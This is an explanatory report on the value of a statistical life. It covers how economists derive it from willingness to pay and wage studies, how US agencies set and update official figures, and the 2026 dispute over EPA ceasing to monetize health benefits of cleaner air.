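# The Value of a Statistical Life and the Pricing of Small Risks of Death

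## What the value of a statistical life is and how governments use it

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Economists infer it from wages, purchases and surveys. Governments use it to judge whether a rule that makes roads, workplaces or air safer is worth its cost. The newest official figures in the United States are about $14 million.

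*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide by the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to its own practice, gives an example of how to calculate the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million. The reduction would prevent one expected death across the group (100,000 × 1/100,000), so the group's VSL is $10 million.

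An expected death, or statistical death, is an average. If each of the 100,000 people independently ran that 1-in-100,000 risk for a year, there would be a 37% chance that nobody died from it, a 37% chance that one person did and a 26% chance that two or more did. Nobody knows beforehand who would die without the safety measure, and it is usually impossible to tell afterwards whose life it saved. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, therefore describes the VSL as the value a population places on avoiding the death of an unidentified individual.

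The name can mislead, because the VSL reflects what people would pay beforehand to lower a small risk of death, not the price of a named person's life. EPA says explicitly that it does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent a particular individual's certain death. It also differs from a court award, which compensates a family after a death, typically for lost income and support. Nobody in the example has agreed to die for $10 million. A person who gives up $100 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000 may not accept any sum in exchange for certain death, and most people could not raise $10 million to escape it. EPA's rules typically lower a person's yearly risk by at most 1 in 1,000, and the VSL is meant for changes of about that size or smaller.

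### From lost earnings to willingness to pay

Analysts once put a money value on preventing a death by adding up the person's expected future earnings, discounted to the present. This method is easy to apply, but it gives little or no value to the lives of people who are retired or work without pay. It measures the economy's loss from a death and leaves out people's own wish to stay alive.

In his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed instead to find out what the people at risk would pay to reduce it. He also distinguished between identified and statistical lives. Strangers send money when a particular child needs an expensive operation, but hardly anyone donates when a hospital deteriorates for lack of tax revenue and a few more patients die each year as a result. Schelling was writing about the deaths of people nobody can identify, which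 are the deaths most safety policy prevents.

In 1982, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration still used lost earnings to value the deaths that would be avoided by making employers label hazardous chemicals in the workplace. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal rules for the White House, objected that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits. The economist W. Kip Viscusi then redid the calculation with a VSL from studies of wages in dangerous jobs. The benefits rose roughly tenfold and exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration let the rule go ahead. The higher value helped save a regulation that industry would have to pay for, although people often suspect that pricing risk favors industry. EPA issued its first economic guidance in 1983, with a VSL range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars.

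Some economists who accept the method want to replace the term. Trudy Ann Cameron argued in *Euthanizing the Value of a Statistical Life* (2010) that it misleads the public about what economists measure, and she suggested speaking of people's willingness to swap other goods for a tiny reduction in risk. EPA made a similar case that year, proposing the term "value of mortality risk" and a smaller unit, dollars per person for a one-in-a-million change in the chance of dying. On that scale a VSL of $10 million becomes $10 per micro-risk, which sounds much less like the price of someone's life. The change would not affect the underlying theory, the data or the total benefits of any policy, as EPA points out. The old term is still in use despite both proposals.

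### From exposure to deaths to dollars

To apply the VSL to a pollution rule, an agency first estimates how much the rule will reduce the concentration of the pollutant in the air people breathe. It then estimates how many deaths the reduction will prevent, using the size of the exposed population, its existing death rate, and a concentration-response function, which is an estimate from epidemiological studies of how mortality changes with the concentration. Finally, it multiplies the expected number of deaths avoided by the VSL and adjusts for the delay between breathing cleaner air and having a lower risk of death.

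A large recent example is EPA's 2024 standard for fine particles (PM2.5), which are less than 2.5 micrometers across and can travel deep into the lungs. The agency lowered the permitted annual average from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter. In the announcement, quoted in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026), it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and 290,000 lost workdays in 2032. It put net benefits that year at up to $46 billion, or as much as $77 for every dollar spent. Dividing $46 billion by 4,500 gives about $10 million per death, roughly a typical VSL. The match is inexact because the total also covers illness and subtracts costs, but it shows that deaths account for nearly all of the money.

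The exact VSL changes the outcome only when costs and benefits are close, and for this rule they are far apart. On those upper-end figures, the rule costs about $600 million a year, and the VSL would have to be too high by a factor of dozens before the costs exceeded the benefits. The ratio was almost as large in EPA's review of clean-air rules from 1970 to 1990, which had a central estimate of $22.2 trillion in benefits against $523 billion in costs, according to Random Lengths News' *When Lives Don't Count* (2026).

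These calculations have a smaller legal role than their prominence suggests. An executive order requires a cost-benefit analysis for federal rules with an economic impact of $100 million or more. But according to EPA, the Safe Drinking Water Act is the only federal environmental statute that explicitly calls for one, and the Clean Air Act forbids the agency to set its air-quality standards that way. EPA therefore could not legally base its choice of 9 micrograms on the cost-benefit results. The analysis informed the public and justified the decision, and Hubbell and Krupnick note that its results filled the first paragraph of EPA's press release.

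### The official values in 2026

The two newest American figures are nearly the same. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. For the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives a central value of $14.1 million for deaths avoided in 2026, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million, all in 2025 dollars. That range is wide enough to change decisions, since a rule that costs $10 million per death avoided would fail a cost-benefit test at the low value and pass at the central one.

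Both departments update older estimates rather than run a new study each year. HHS starts from a literature review that produced a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million, with a midpoint of $9.0 million, at 2013 prices and incomes. *Updating Value per Statistical Life (VSL) Estimates for Inflation* (Robinson, Baxter and Raich, 2021) describes the method HHS uses to adjust these figures. Analysts raise them by consumer-price inflation and again by growth in real earnings, assuming that a 1% rise in real income raises the VSL by 1%. The two adjustments together have added about 55% since 2013. For future years HHS assumes real growth of 1.117% a year, which takes the central value to $15.6 million by 2035 before any inflation. The Department of Transportation has updated its 2012 value of $9.1 million in the same way. The close agreement between the departments is therefore weaker evidence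 than it looks, because they began from similar readings of the research about a decade ago and have applied similar adjustments since.

EPA's default is older, based on 26 studies that the agency reviewed in the 1990s, 21 of them on wages. Its guidance recommends using $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis, for everyone regardless of age or income. Inflation alone would bring that to nearly $12 million in 2025 dollars. In 2004, EPA's air office switched to a figure about 11% lower, drawn from newer surveys of the literature. EPA never put the lower figure through scientific peer review, and it later went back to the original until it could finish a proper revision.

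In *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public projects, HM Treasury asks officials to count every benefit, cost and risk that affects the wellbeing of UK residents. British officials call the value of a statistical life the value of a prevented fatality. The Department for Transport put it at roughly £2 million for road deaths at the start of the 2020s, a small fraction of the American values even after currency conversion. Part of the gap arises because the British figure is based on surveys and the American ones largely on wages.

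### EPA stops putting a dollar value on cleaner air

In January 2026 EPA published a rule on emissions from new gas-burning turbines. In the accompanying economic analysis, EPA (2026) said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it was confident enough in its models to do so again. In the meantime, it would keep counting tons of emissions.

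The agency cited uncertainty, writing that past analyses had given the public a "false sense of precision". It was especially critical of the benefit-per-ton method, which assigns every ton of pollution the same average benefit regardless of where it is emitted or who lives downwind. It also questioned whether analysts should count benefits in places that already meet the national air-quality standards, and it promised peer review of any new methods it develops.

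The complaint about averages has some merit, and EPA had meant the per-ton method only as a screening tool. But most of the listed doubts concern the steps from tons to deaths, and the valuation of mortality is only one item among many, so the decision is hardly a judgment on the VSL. The remedy also goes well beyond the complaint, since the turbine analysis includes neither a dollar range for health nor an estimate of deaths. It does include dollar figures for industry, with $19.4 million in costs from the stricter limits and $53.2 million to $106.4 million in savings from a looser limit on certain large, efficient turbines, in present value at a 3% discount rate.

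For this rule the omission may matter little, because EPA expects it to lower nitrogen-oxide emissions in 2032 by only 15 to 296 tons. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that a 2024 analysis of tighter turbine limits estimated the health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year. The precedent matters more, because an internal email applied the new language to all proposals from EPA's air office, including the repeal of carbon limits on power plants, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

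Hubbell and Krupnick, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, dispute each of the agency's arguments. They write that EPA has published confidence ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that outside scientific panels have repeatedly endorsed its methods. Cost estimates are uncertain too, they add, yet the agency still published them. On air that already meets the standard, they write that studies show no threshold below which fine particles stop killing people, and that the standard itself reflects a policy judgment about a margin of safety. Hubbell led the EPA team that built the agency's benefits software, so he is defending his own work. But the point about costs still holds, because leaving out uncertain benefits while keeping uncertain costs biases the comparison. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, told Hirji, in *EPA will no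 longer consider value of human health benefits*, that the agency could simply have given a range. Seth Johnson, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, told Random Lengths News that EPA had given no hint of the change when it proposed the rule, so the public had no chance to comment on it.

The agency denies that it now ignores health. "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering," a spokeswoman wrote to Hirji, and EPA's press secretary told reporters that the pause would last while the agency reconsiders its numbers, according to KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). The analysis does contain several pages on asthma, heart disease and early death, but readers have no way to weigh these effects against a cost in dollars. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) also thought the outcry was overdone. Its commentary, which also ran as Mondaq's *Debate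 Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*, argued that Congress told EPA to set air standards without weighing industry's costs against monetized health benefits, so the legal basis of those standards is unchanged.

The courts have so far left the fine-particle standard in place, with a federal appeals court upholding it in June 2026, according to Jones (2026), in *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*. But larger repeals have gone ahead elsewhere. EPA claimed savings of more than $1.3 trillion when it ended greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles in February, and about $310 billion when it repealed key carbon limits for power plants in September, according to Jones (2026), in *EPA Emissions Repeal*. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, by Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell, put the added health harm from dirtier air at about $780 billion, on top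 of the climate damage. That estimate covers only power plants and light-duty vehicles, while EPA's savings also include heavier trucks, so the totals can't simply be subtracted from each other.

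## The value as a rate of exchange between money and survival

Agencies apply the same VSL whether a rule lowers each person's risk by 1 in a million or by 1 in 10,000. This makes sense only if people would pay in proportion to the reduction. Economists derive both the VSL and the conditions for proportionality from a model of one person who can give up money for a better chance of survival.

### Deriving the formula

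Suppose a person has wealth w and a chance p of dying this year. If she lives, her wealth gives her a utility of u(w), where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for her. If she dies, it gives her v(w), which reflects how much she cares about leaving money to others. Her expected utility weights each outcome by its probability:

(1 − p)·u(w) + p·v(w)

The utility of living includes all the health, income and further years of life that a person can expect if she survives the coming year (Hammitt 2020, *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*). Someone who learns that she will earn less in the future therefore has a lower VSL today, even if her savings haven't changed.

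Now suppose she can lower her risk of death by a tiny amount d. This shifts a probability of d from dying to living, so her expected utility rises by d × [u(w) − v(w)]. In exchange she pays a small sum m. If she lives, the payment costs her m × u′(w), where u′(w) is her marginal utility of wealth, or the utility of one more dollar. If she dies, it costs m × v′(w), because her heirs receive less. The most she would pay is the sum at which the expected cost equals the gain. Dividing that sum by d gives the VSL:

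VSL = m/d = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p)·u′(w) + p·v′(w)]

The numerator is how much more utility she gets from living than from dying. The denominator is the utility she expects to lose by giving up a dollar, allowing for the chance that she will not be alive to miss it. Dividing the first by the second cancels the unit of utility and leaves an amount in dollars, so nobody has to measure how good a life is on an absolute scale.

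Cropper, Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions*, describe the same quantity with a graph of wealth against the chance of survival. An indifference curve joins all the combinations that a person finds equally good, and the VSL is the curve's slope at her current position. The slope describes the curve only near that point and can be quite different elsewhere.

### How wealth and existing risk change the VSL

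The usual assumptions are that people prefer living to dying, that a dollar is worth more to them alive than dead, and that extra dollars matter less as they get richer. Under these assumptions, a richer person has a higher VSL for two reasons. Wealth adds more to the utility of living than to the utility of dying, so the gap between them, which is the numerator of the VSL, grows. She also loses less utility when she gives up a dollar, so the denominator shrinks.

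The theory is less clear about how fast the VSL rises with wealth. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage rise in the VSL for each 1% rise in wealth or income. HHS sets it at one. In the standard model, the elasticity should exceed a person's relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra dollars lose their usefulness as she gets richer. Hammitt notes that estimates of relative risk aversion start at around one and many exceed five, while most estimates of the income elasticity are one or lower, which is hard to reconcile with the model. One possible explanation, which he credits to Evans and Smith (2010), is that people can also change how many hours they work. The elasticity then no longer has to exceed relative risk aversion.

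A person's VSL also rises with her existing risk of death. The more likely she is to die, the less likely she is to have any use for the money she gives up, so she will pay more for the same reduction in risk. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) named this the "dead-anyway" effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*. In their example, a person has wealth of 50 units and a utility of 10 + 5 ln(w) if she lives and ln(w) if she dies. The formula then gives a VSL of 256 units when she faces no risk, 321 when her risk of death is 25%, and 427 when it is 50%.

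Pratt and Zeckhauser also discuss a version of Russian roulette. Removing the only bullet from a six-chamber gun lowers the risk of death by one in six, and so does removing one bullet of four. Most people think the first is worth more. Expected-utility theory implies that a player should pay more for the second, because she still faces three bullets and has an even chance of being dead anyway. People seem to put extra weight on reaching certainty, which the theory does not allow for.

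The dead-anyway effect depends on money being worth less after death, which is not true for everyone. Breyer and Felder (2002), in *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, consider a person who cares about her heirs and whose main asset is her future salary. If she can't buy life insurance, her death would leave the family poor, and an extra dollar could then be worth more to them than it is to her while she is alive. If so, a higher risk of death would make her keep more money for them and pay less for safety. Breyer and Felder describe the evidence as inconclusive. In a survey by Smith and Desvousges (1987), for example, people usually offered more when their existing risk was smaller, the opposite of the dead-anyway effect.

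This disagreement matters little for most regulation, because the effect is tiny when nearly everyone survives the year. Hammitt shows that when a person's chance of survival rises, her VSL can fall at most in inverse proportion. An increase from 99% to 99.9% therefore lowers it by less than 1%. The effect is large only for people in serious danger. If a patient's chance of survival fell to 50%, for example, her VSL could rise from $10 million to almost $20 million.

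Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that it would be a mistake to fund that patient's treatment at the higher figure. She would spend freely because she probably won't live to use her money, but taxpayers still have uses for theirs. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before learning who will be at high risk. If everyone has the same wealth and all the lives at stake are equally long and good, people would want each public dollar to buy the same reduction in risk wherever the government spends it. That policy saves the most lives for the budget. To follow it, analysts have to remove the dead-anyway effect from people's willingness to pay.

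### Why payments are proportional only for small risks

The theory predicts that people will pay almost exactly twice as much for twice the reduction in risk, as long as the reductions are small. If a safety measure lowers someone's risk of death by 1 in a million and costs her a few dollars, she ends up almost exactly as rich and as safe as before. Every term in the VSL formula is nearly unchanged, so she should pay about as much for a second reduction of that size as for the first. Researchers use this prediction to check whether survey answers make sense.

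Paying for a large reduction in risk leaves her safer, which weakens the dead-anyway effect, and poorer, which makes each further dollar harder to give up. Both changes lower what she will pay for the next unit of safety. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's example, the person pays at most 15.7 of her 50 units of wealth to cut her risk from 25% to 18.75%. Multiplying the reduction by her initial VSL of 321 would give 20 units, about a quarter too much.

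People whose risk is already low would pay less than their VSL multiplied by the risk reduction, and nearly all of that shortfall arises because paying makes them poorer. Hammitt calculates what a person with $60,000, a VSL of $10 million and a 1% risk of dying this year would pay. If her VSL falls in proportion to her wealth, she would pay $992 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000, close to the $1,000 that multiplication gives. She would pay $9,210 for a reduction of 1 in 1,000, compared with $10,000 by multiplication. She would pay $48,600 to eliminate the 1% risk entirely, while multiplication gives $100,000, which is more than she has.

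Hammitt finds it implausible that anyone in this position would spend $48,600. American households with about that income spend roughly $54,000 a year in total, including $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food. The payment falls to $31,100 if the elasticity is three, the high end of estimates, but that is still more than half of what the person has. He gets it down to about $16,000 only by assuming an elasticity of ten, far above anything in the literature. The corrected figures are better than the proportional ones for large risks, but they are still extrapolations from what people pay to avoid much smaller risks.

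The payment's share of the budget is therefore a better guide to whether proportionality holds than the size of the risk alone. Cropper and colleagues give the example of a person who would pay $7 to lower her risk by 1 in a million. At the same rate, she would have to pay $700,000 for a reduction of 1 in 10, which few people could raise.

### A worked example

The following example is the author's own illustration, not an estimate from the literature. It assumes that:

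- dying would cost a person as much utility as losing 180 times her yearly consumption, valued at what an extra dollar is worth to her now (V = 180);
- her relative risk aversion is 2, so doubling her consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter;
- she pays to remove the whole of a one-time risk d, with all the money coming out of a single year's consumption;
- she pays before she runs the risk, so the money is gone whether or not she would have died.

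The last assumption removes the dead-anyway effect. The example also assumes that the payment does not make her later years worse. A V of 180 corresponds to a VSL of $10.8 million for someone who spends $60,000 a year.

With relative risk aversion of 2, the utility of a year's consumption c is a constant minus 1/c. Set her normal consumption to 1. If she gives up a share x of it, she has 1 − x left and loses 1/(1 − x) − 1 in utility, which simplifies to x/(1 − x). Removing the risk is worth V × d on the same scale. She will pay up to the point where the two are equal:

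x/(1 − x) = Vd, so x = Vd/(1 + Vd)

The proportional answer is Vd. If someone instead offers her extra consumption to accept the risk, the same steps give a minimum compensation of Vd/(1 − Vd). The table shows all three amounts as a share of one year's consumption.

| Size of the risk | Proportional answer | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
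| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 15% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 180% | 64% | No sum is enough |

The correction is too small to matter for a risk change of 1 in 10,000, which *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* gives as an example of what a typical policy does for each person affected. At 1 in 1,000, roughly the upper limit of EPA's rules, the proportional answer (the risk change multiplied by the ordinary VSL) is 18% higher than her willingness to pay. At 1 in 100 it is 2.8 times her willingness to pay, because her average payment per expected death avoided has fallen from 180 years of consumption to 64.

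In this example, the payment falls short of the proportional amount by the share of consumption she gives up, so someone who pays 15% of her consumption pays 15% less than proportionality implies. The rule is exact only when relative risk aversion is 2, but it shows roughly when the correction becomes important.

*Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) applies the same formula to a whole population. It uses a VSL of $10.8 million and yearly consumption of $45,000 per person, which implies a V of 240. That would raise the payments in the table to 2.3%, 19% and 71%.

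Changing the level of risk aversion makes little difference until the risk is large. With V back at 180, the payment to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk is 16% of consumption if relative risk aversion is 1 and 14% if it is 3. For a 1 in 100 risk, the payments are 83% and 53%. Hammitt's results for a risk of that size are 81% of wealth with an elasticity of one and 52% with an elasticity of three, and the example's 64% lies between them.

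Risks of death near 1 in 100 rarely arise in ordinary regulation, but they can in a severe pandemic. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, for example, corrects the VSL because yearly death risks in its model change by almost 1 in 100.

### Paying over several years

The assumption that lowers the payments in the table most is that all the money comes out of one year. If the person could instead borrow without interest and repay in equal amounts over ten years, she would give up about 15% of her consumption each year to remove a 1 in 100 risk. That adds up to 1.5 years of consumption, compared with 0.64 when she has to pay at once and 1.8 under proportionality. For a 1 in 1,000 risk, the total is 17.7% of a year's consumption, almost the full proportional answer of 18%. She is willing to pay more in total because spreading the payments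 spares her the deepest cuts in consumption, so giving up each dollar reduces her wellbeing less.

Hall and colleagues expect something similar for a whole economy. A country can invest less for a while instead of cutting consumption all at once, which they think would probably put its willingness to pay between the proportional and corrected answers.

Many people can't spread payments this way. Hammitt puts the median American household's wealth in 2016 at about $95,000, but only $30,000 without the value of its home. Lenders may also be reluctant to lend someone more than a year's income for a safety measure they can't repossess. And borrowing helps only with occasional risks. If a hazard such as air pollution returns every year, people have to pay for next year's safety out of next year's income, and Hammitt points out that they can't keep making a payment every year that they could manage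 once.

### Being paid to accept a risk

The last column of the table shows willingness to accept, the least the person would take as compensation for an increase in risk. For tiny risks it is almost the same as willingness to pay. At 1 in 10,000 the two differ by less than 0.1% of a year's consumption. Cropper and colleagues define the VSL as the value that both approach, per unit of risk, as the change in risk shrinks to zero. In theory, then, it matters little which of the two a study measured if the change in risk was small.

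The amount a person would pay to remove a risk of death and the amount she would demand to take it on move further apart as the risk grows. Each additional dollar matters more to her as paying makes her poorer, and less as compensation makes her richer, which limits what she will pay and raises what she demands. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, she would pay 15% of a year's consumption to remove it but demand 22% to take it on.

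In the example, no sum is enough once the risk reaches 1 in 180. With relative risk aversion of 2, even unlimited spending in a single year adds only a limited amount of utility, which at that risk no longer makes up for the chance of dying. The threshold depends on the model's assumptions. If relative risk aversion is 1, extra money can add unlimited utility, and she would accept a 1 in 100 risk for about five times her yearly consumption. If it stays at 2 but she receives the money over ten years, the threshold rises to about 1 in 19. The figure of 1 in 180 is therefore not evidence of the risk at which real people would refuse.

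The two measures differ most when death is certain. Linnerooth (1979), in *The Value of Human Life*, studies a person with no family or heirs and finds that no amount of money could compensate him for certain, immediate death, although his budget limits what he could pay to escape it.

In *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic, and at Gunpoint*, Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2021) report that Jones-Lee (1974) showed that a finite sum could compensate a person even for imminent death if they cared enough about leaving money to others. Using a model fitted to American household data, Hugonnier and colleagues also estimate that people would pay $251,000 to avoid certain death, about a twentieth of the $4.98 million VSL from the same model. People can afford a small amount of safety at a rate that they could never pay for all of it, so the gap doesn't mean that the VSL is inflated.

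People can therefore value a risk that falls on one person very differently from the same expected loss spread over a town. Pratt and Zeckhauser imagine a community near a toxic waste dump that pays $1 million to prevent a tenth of an expected death, which implies a VSL of $10 million. A typical individual who faced the 10% risk alone would be unlikely to pay $1 million to remove it, because few people have that much money. But she could reasonably demand far more than $1 million to accept it.

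## Estimates from the wages of dangerous jobs

Many people choose between jobs that differ in pay and danger, though few could say what they would pay for a little more safety. A hedonic wage study infers the price of risk from those job choices by comparing the pay of similar workers in more and less dangerous jobs. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, call the extra pay for dangerous work "the most enduring measure" of how people make decisions about their own safety.

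### Why pay rises with risk

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that unpleasant or risky jobs have to pay more. Viscusi (1993), in *The Value of Risks to Life and Health*, explains the modern version of this idea in terms of employers' costs and workers' tastes. Safety costs money, so a firm can keep the same profit by offering either a safer job at lower pay or a more dangerous one at higher pay. Some firms can remove a hazard more cheaply than others, and workers differ in how much extra pay they want for extra risk. Each worker takes the job she likes best among those on offer, so the people who mind danger least tend to end up in the dangerous jobs.

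A graph of pay against risk for all these workers slopes upward. Each worker has as much safety as she wants at the going price, because if a little extra safety were worth more to her than the pay she would lose, she would have taken a safer job. The slope at her point on the curve is therefore the rate at which she is willing to trade money for survival, which is her VSL. It also equals her employer's cost, per unit of risk removed, of making the job slightly safer.

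The slope applies only to small changes, because different workers are on different parts of the curve. An office worker has already turned down the logger's combination of pay and risk, so an employer would have to offer her more than a logger's wage to take the logger's job. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, describe four studies from the early 1980s in which the curve flattens as risk rises, as this sorting would predict. In those studies' models, workers with a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 have a VSL of $12 million to $22 million, compared with $10 million to $18 million at ten times that risk.

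### From a regression to a dollar figure

Simply comparing average pay would give the wrong answer, because bankers and professors earn more than most miners and are also much safer. Economists use a regression to separate the effect of risk from the other influences on pay. Leaving out some optional terms, the usual equation is:

w = α + β₁H + β₂X + γ₁p + γ₂q + γ₃(q × WC) + ε

Here w is a worker's hourly wage, or more often its logarithm. H stands for personal characteristics such as education and experience, and X for features of the job such as its industry and physical demands. The variable p is the yearly risk of being killed at work, q is the risk of a nonfatal injury, and WC is the compensation an injured worker would receive. The constant α sets the starting level of pay, and ε covers unmeasured influences on pay. Researchers calculate the VSL from γ₁, the effect of fatal risk on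 pay when the other variables stay the same.

Suppose a researcher uses the logarithm of the wage, measures p in deaths per 10,000 workers a year, and finds that γ₁ is 0.02. One more death per 10,000 workers is then associated with about 2% more pay, or $800 a year for someone who earns $40,000. Together, 10,000 such workers receive an extra $8 million for one more expected death, so the VSL is $8 million.

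These invented numbers are close to real ones. *Labor & Personnel Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Neri, reports that workers typically earn $7,600 more a year when their risk of death is higher by 1 in 1,000, which is a VSL of $7.6 million in 2007 dollars. But hardly any workers in the data face a risk that large. Viscusi's 1993 survey puts the average worker's risk of a fatal accident at about 1 in 10,000 a year. Government figures for 1992 to 1995, which Viscusi and Aldy reproduce, range from 1.5 deaths per 100,000 workers in finance to 26.3 in mining. The studies therefore mostly measure pay differences of a few hundred dollars a year, among workers whose pay varies by tens of thousands for other reasons.

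### The main American estimates

Thaler and Rosen (1976), in *The Value of Saving a Life*, produced one of the first estimates. They matched a 1967 survey of workers with death rates that the Society of Actuaries had compiled for 37 occupations. Their VSL is about $1.0 million in 2000 dollars, far below most later figures. The average risk in those occupations was about 1 in 1,000, so the workers had probably chosen them because they minded danger less than most people. The death rates also covered deaths from any cause, on or off the job, and by this measure acting was one of the most dangerous occupations.

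Viscusi and Aldy reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries, over 30 of them on the American labor market. Half of the American studies gave a VSL between $5 million and $12 million in 2000 dollars. The median was about $7 million, or roughly $13 million at 2025 prices. Most of the estimates below $5 million came from the actuaries' data. Many of those above $12 million came from complicated models that did not estimate the trade-off between pay and risk directly, or from studies with unstable results. Viscusi and Aldy most trust Viscusi's own studies, which had unusually detailed information on jobs or better records of deaths, but the results of those studies are close to the median.

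Data on workplace deaths improved in 1992, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began its Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries. The census aims to count every death at work by combining death certificates, compensation claims and other official reports. It finds about 1,000 more deaths a year than an earlier government count based on death certificates alone. A 2015 meta-analysis by Viscusi pooled 550 estimates from 17 studies that used the census. It put the VSL at $10.6 million to $12.2 million in 2020 dollars, according to *A two-stage random-effects estimator for meta-analyses of the value per statistical life* (Newbold, Dockins and colleagues, 2025).

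### Errors in the recorded risk

Researchers rarely know how dangerous each person's job is, so they usually assign each worker the average risk for their industry. A clerk and a roofer at the same construction company then appear to face the same danger. Random errors of this kind bias the estimated effect of risk on wages toward zero. If errors make up half of the variation in recorded risk, the estimated wage premium will be half its true size.

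Mellow and Sider (1983) compared what workers and their employers reported about the same jobs. Workers and employers agreed on the industry 84% of the time and on the occupation only 58% of the time. The mismatched industries alone cut the estimated premium for injury risk by about half. Moore and Viscusi (1988) estimated the VSL with two sources of data on deaths and got $3.2 million from an older BLS survey of employers and $9.4 million from death certificates, in 2000 dollars.

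The pooled evidence doesn't clearly show that better data raise the VSL, although both results suggest they should. The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* reports a mean of $5.3 million for studies that used the American census of deaths and $9.9 million for other studies of wages and purchases, in 2022 dollars. It doesn't adjust these means for differences in country, period or method, so they are not good evidence that using the census lowers the estimate. But they make it harder to assume that measurement error has kept today's estimates too low.

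### Unmeasured ability and unpleasant work

Productive workers can earn more, and they often give up some of that extra pay for a safer job. If the regression doesn't measure productivity well, it will attribute their higher pay to safety and underestimate the premium for danger. Hwang, Reed and Hubbard (1992) calculated that this could bias the estimated premium by about 50% and might even make it negative.

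Garen (1988) considered skills that matter more in dangerous jobs, such as staying calm under stress. He used instrumental variables, which are outside factors that influence a worker's choice of job but should affect her pay only through that choice. The premium roughly doubled, and his VSL of $17.3 million is among the highest in the survey by Viscusi and Aldy. But suitable outside factors are hard to find, and OECD averages are almost the same for studies that used the technique ($7.0 million) and those that did not ($6.8 million).

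Other studies follow the same people as they change jobs, which removes the effect of any ability that stays constant. Brown (1980) did this with young men between 1966 and 1973, using the same actuarial death rates as Thaler and Rosen. He estimated a premium nearly three times theirs, which suggests that unmeasured ability had held their estimate down. But he did not find the extra pay that the theory predicts for several other unpleasant features of work. Reviewing the field in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, Lavetti (2023) concludes that such studies reduced the bias from ability but revealed how important other biases were.

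The premium can also look too large because, as Shogren and Stamland (2002) point out, people who are good at avoiding injury may be more willing to take dangerous jobs. In their simulations, ignoring this could overstate the premium by a factor of four. Viscusi and Aldy reply that the size of the error depends on whether employers can tell careful workers from careless ones. Some evidence suggests that employers can. Smokers have more accidents at work than nonsmokers in equally risky industries, and Viscusi and Hersch (2001) found that smokers also receive a smaller premium for risk.

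Dangerous work is often also hot, noisy or exhausting, and workers may want extra pay for that. A study that leaves these features out will attribute too much of the extra pay to the risk of death. Viscusi (1981) found that omitting nonfatal injuries inflated the premium for fatal risk among union members. But including injuries makes the two effects hard to separate, because jobs with many injuries also tend to have many deaths. Several studies that included both found no clear effect for at least one of them. In the OECD data, the mean VSL is $7.6 million in studies that control for injuries and $6.1 million in those that don't. This is the opposite of what the bias from omitting injuries would produce, although the two groups of studies may differ in other ways.

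### Workers who misjudge the danger

Pay can compensate workers only for the risks they know about. Workers who underestimate the danger of a job will accept too little pay for it, so the estimated VSL will be too low. The estimate will be too high if they exaggerate the danger.

In studies from the late 1970s, Viscusi used both official injury rates and workers' own reports of whether their job was dangerous, and the two measures gave very similar wage premiums. This shows that people broadly know which jobs are dangerous, but not that they can tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 3 in 10,000, a distinction the VSL depends on.

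Gegax, Gerking and Schulze (1991) asked workers by mail to estimate their chance of being killed on the job. The average answer was 9 in 10,000, far above the official average, and the study's VSL estimate was only $2.1 million in 2000 dollars. If most workers overestimate their risk this badly, estimates based on official death rates could be several times too high. But the people surveyed may have had more dangerous jobs than average, so the result can't be used to correct other studies. By 2003, nobody had studied how employers perceive these risks, though employers' beliefs also affect the wages they offer.

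### Weak bargaining power

Some critics doubt that the wage premium for danger exists. *The New York Times* recently explained the VSL with the example of lumberjacks who receive an extra $1,000 a year for a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. A blog post titled *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), which credits the economist Peter Dorman, objected that there is no evidence of workers demanding such pay. Workers who have no better offer are in a poor position to demand it.

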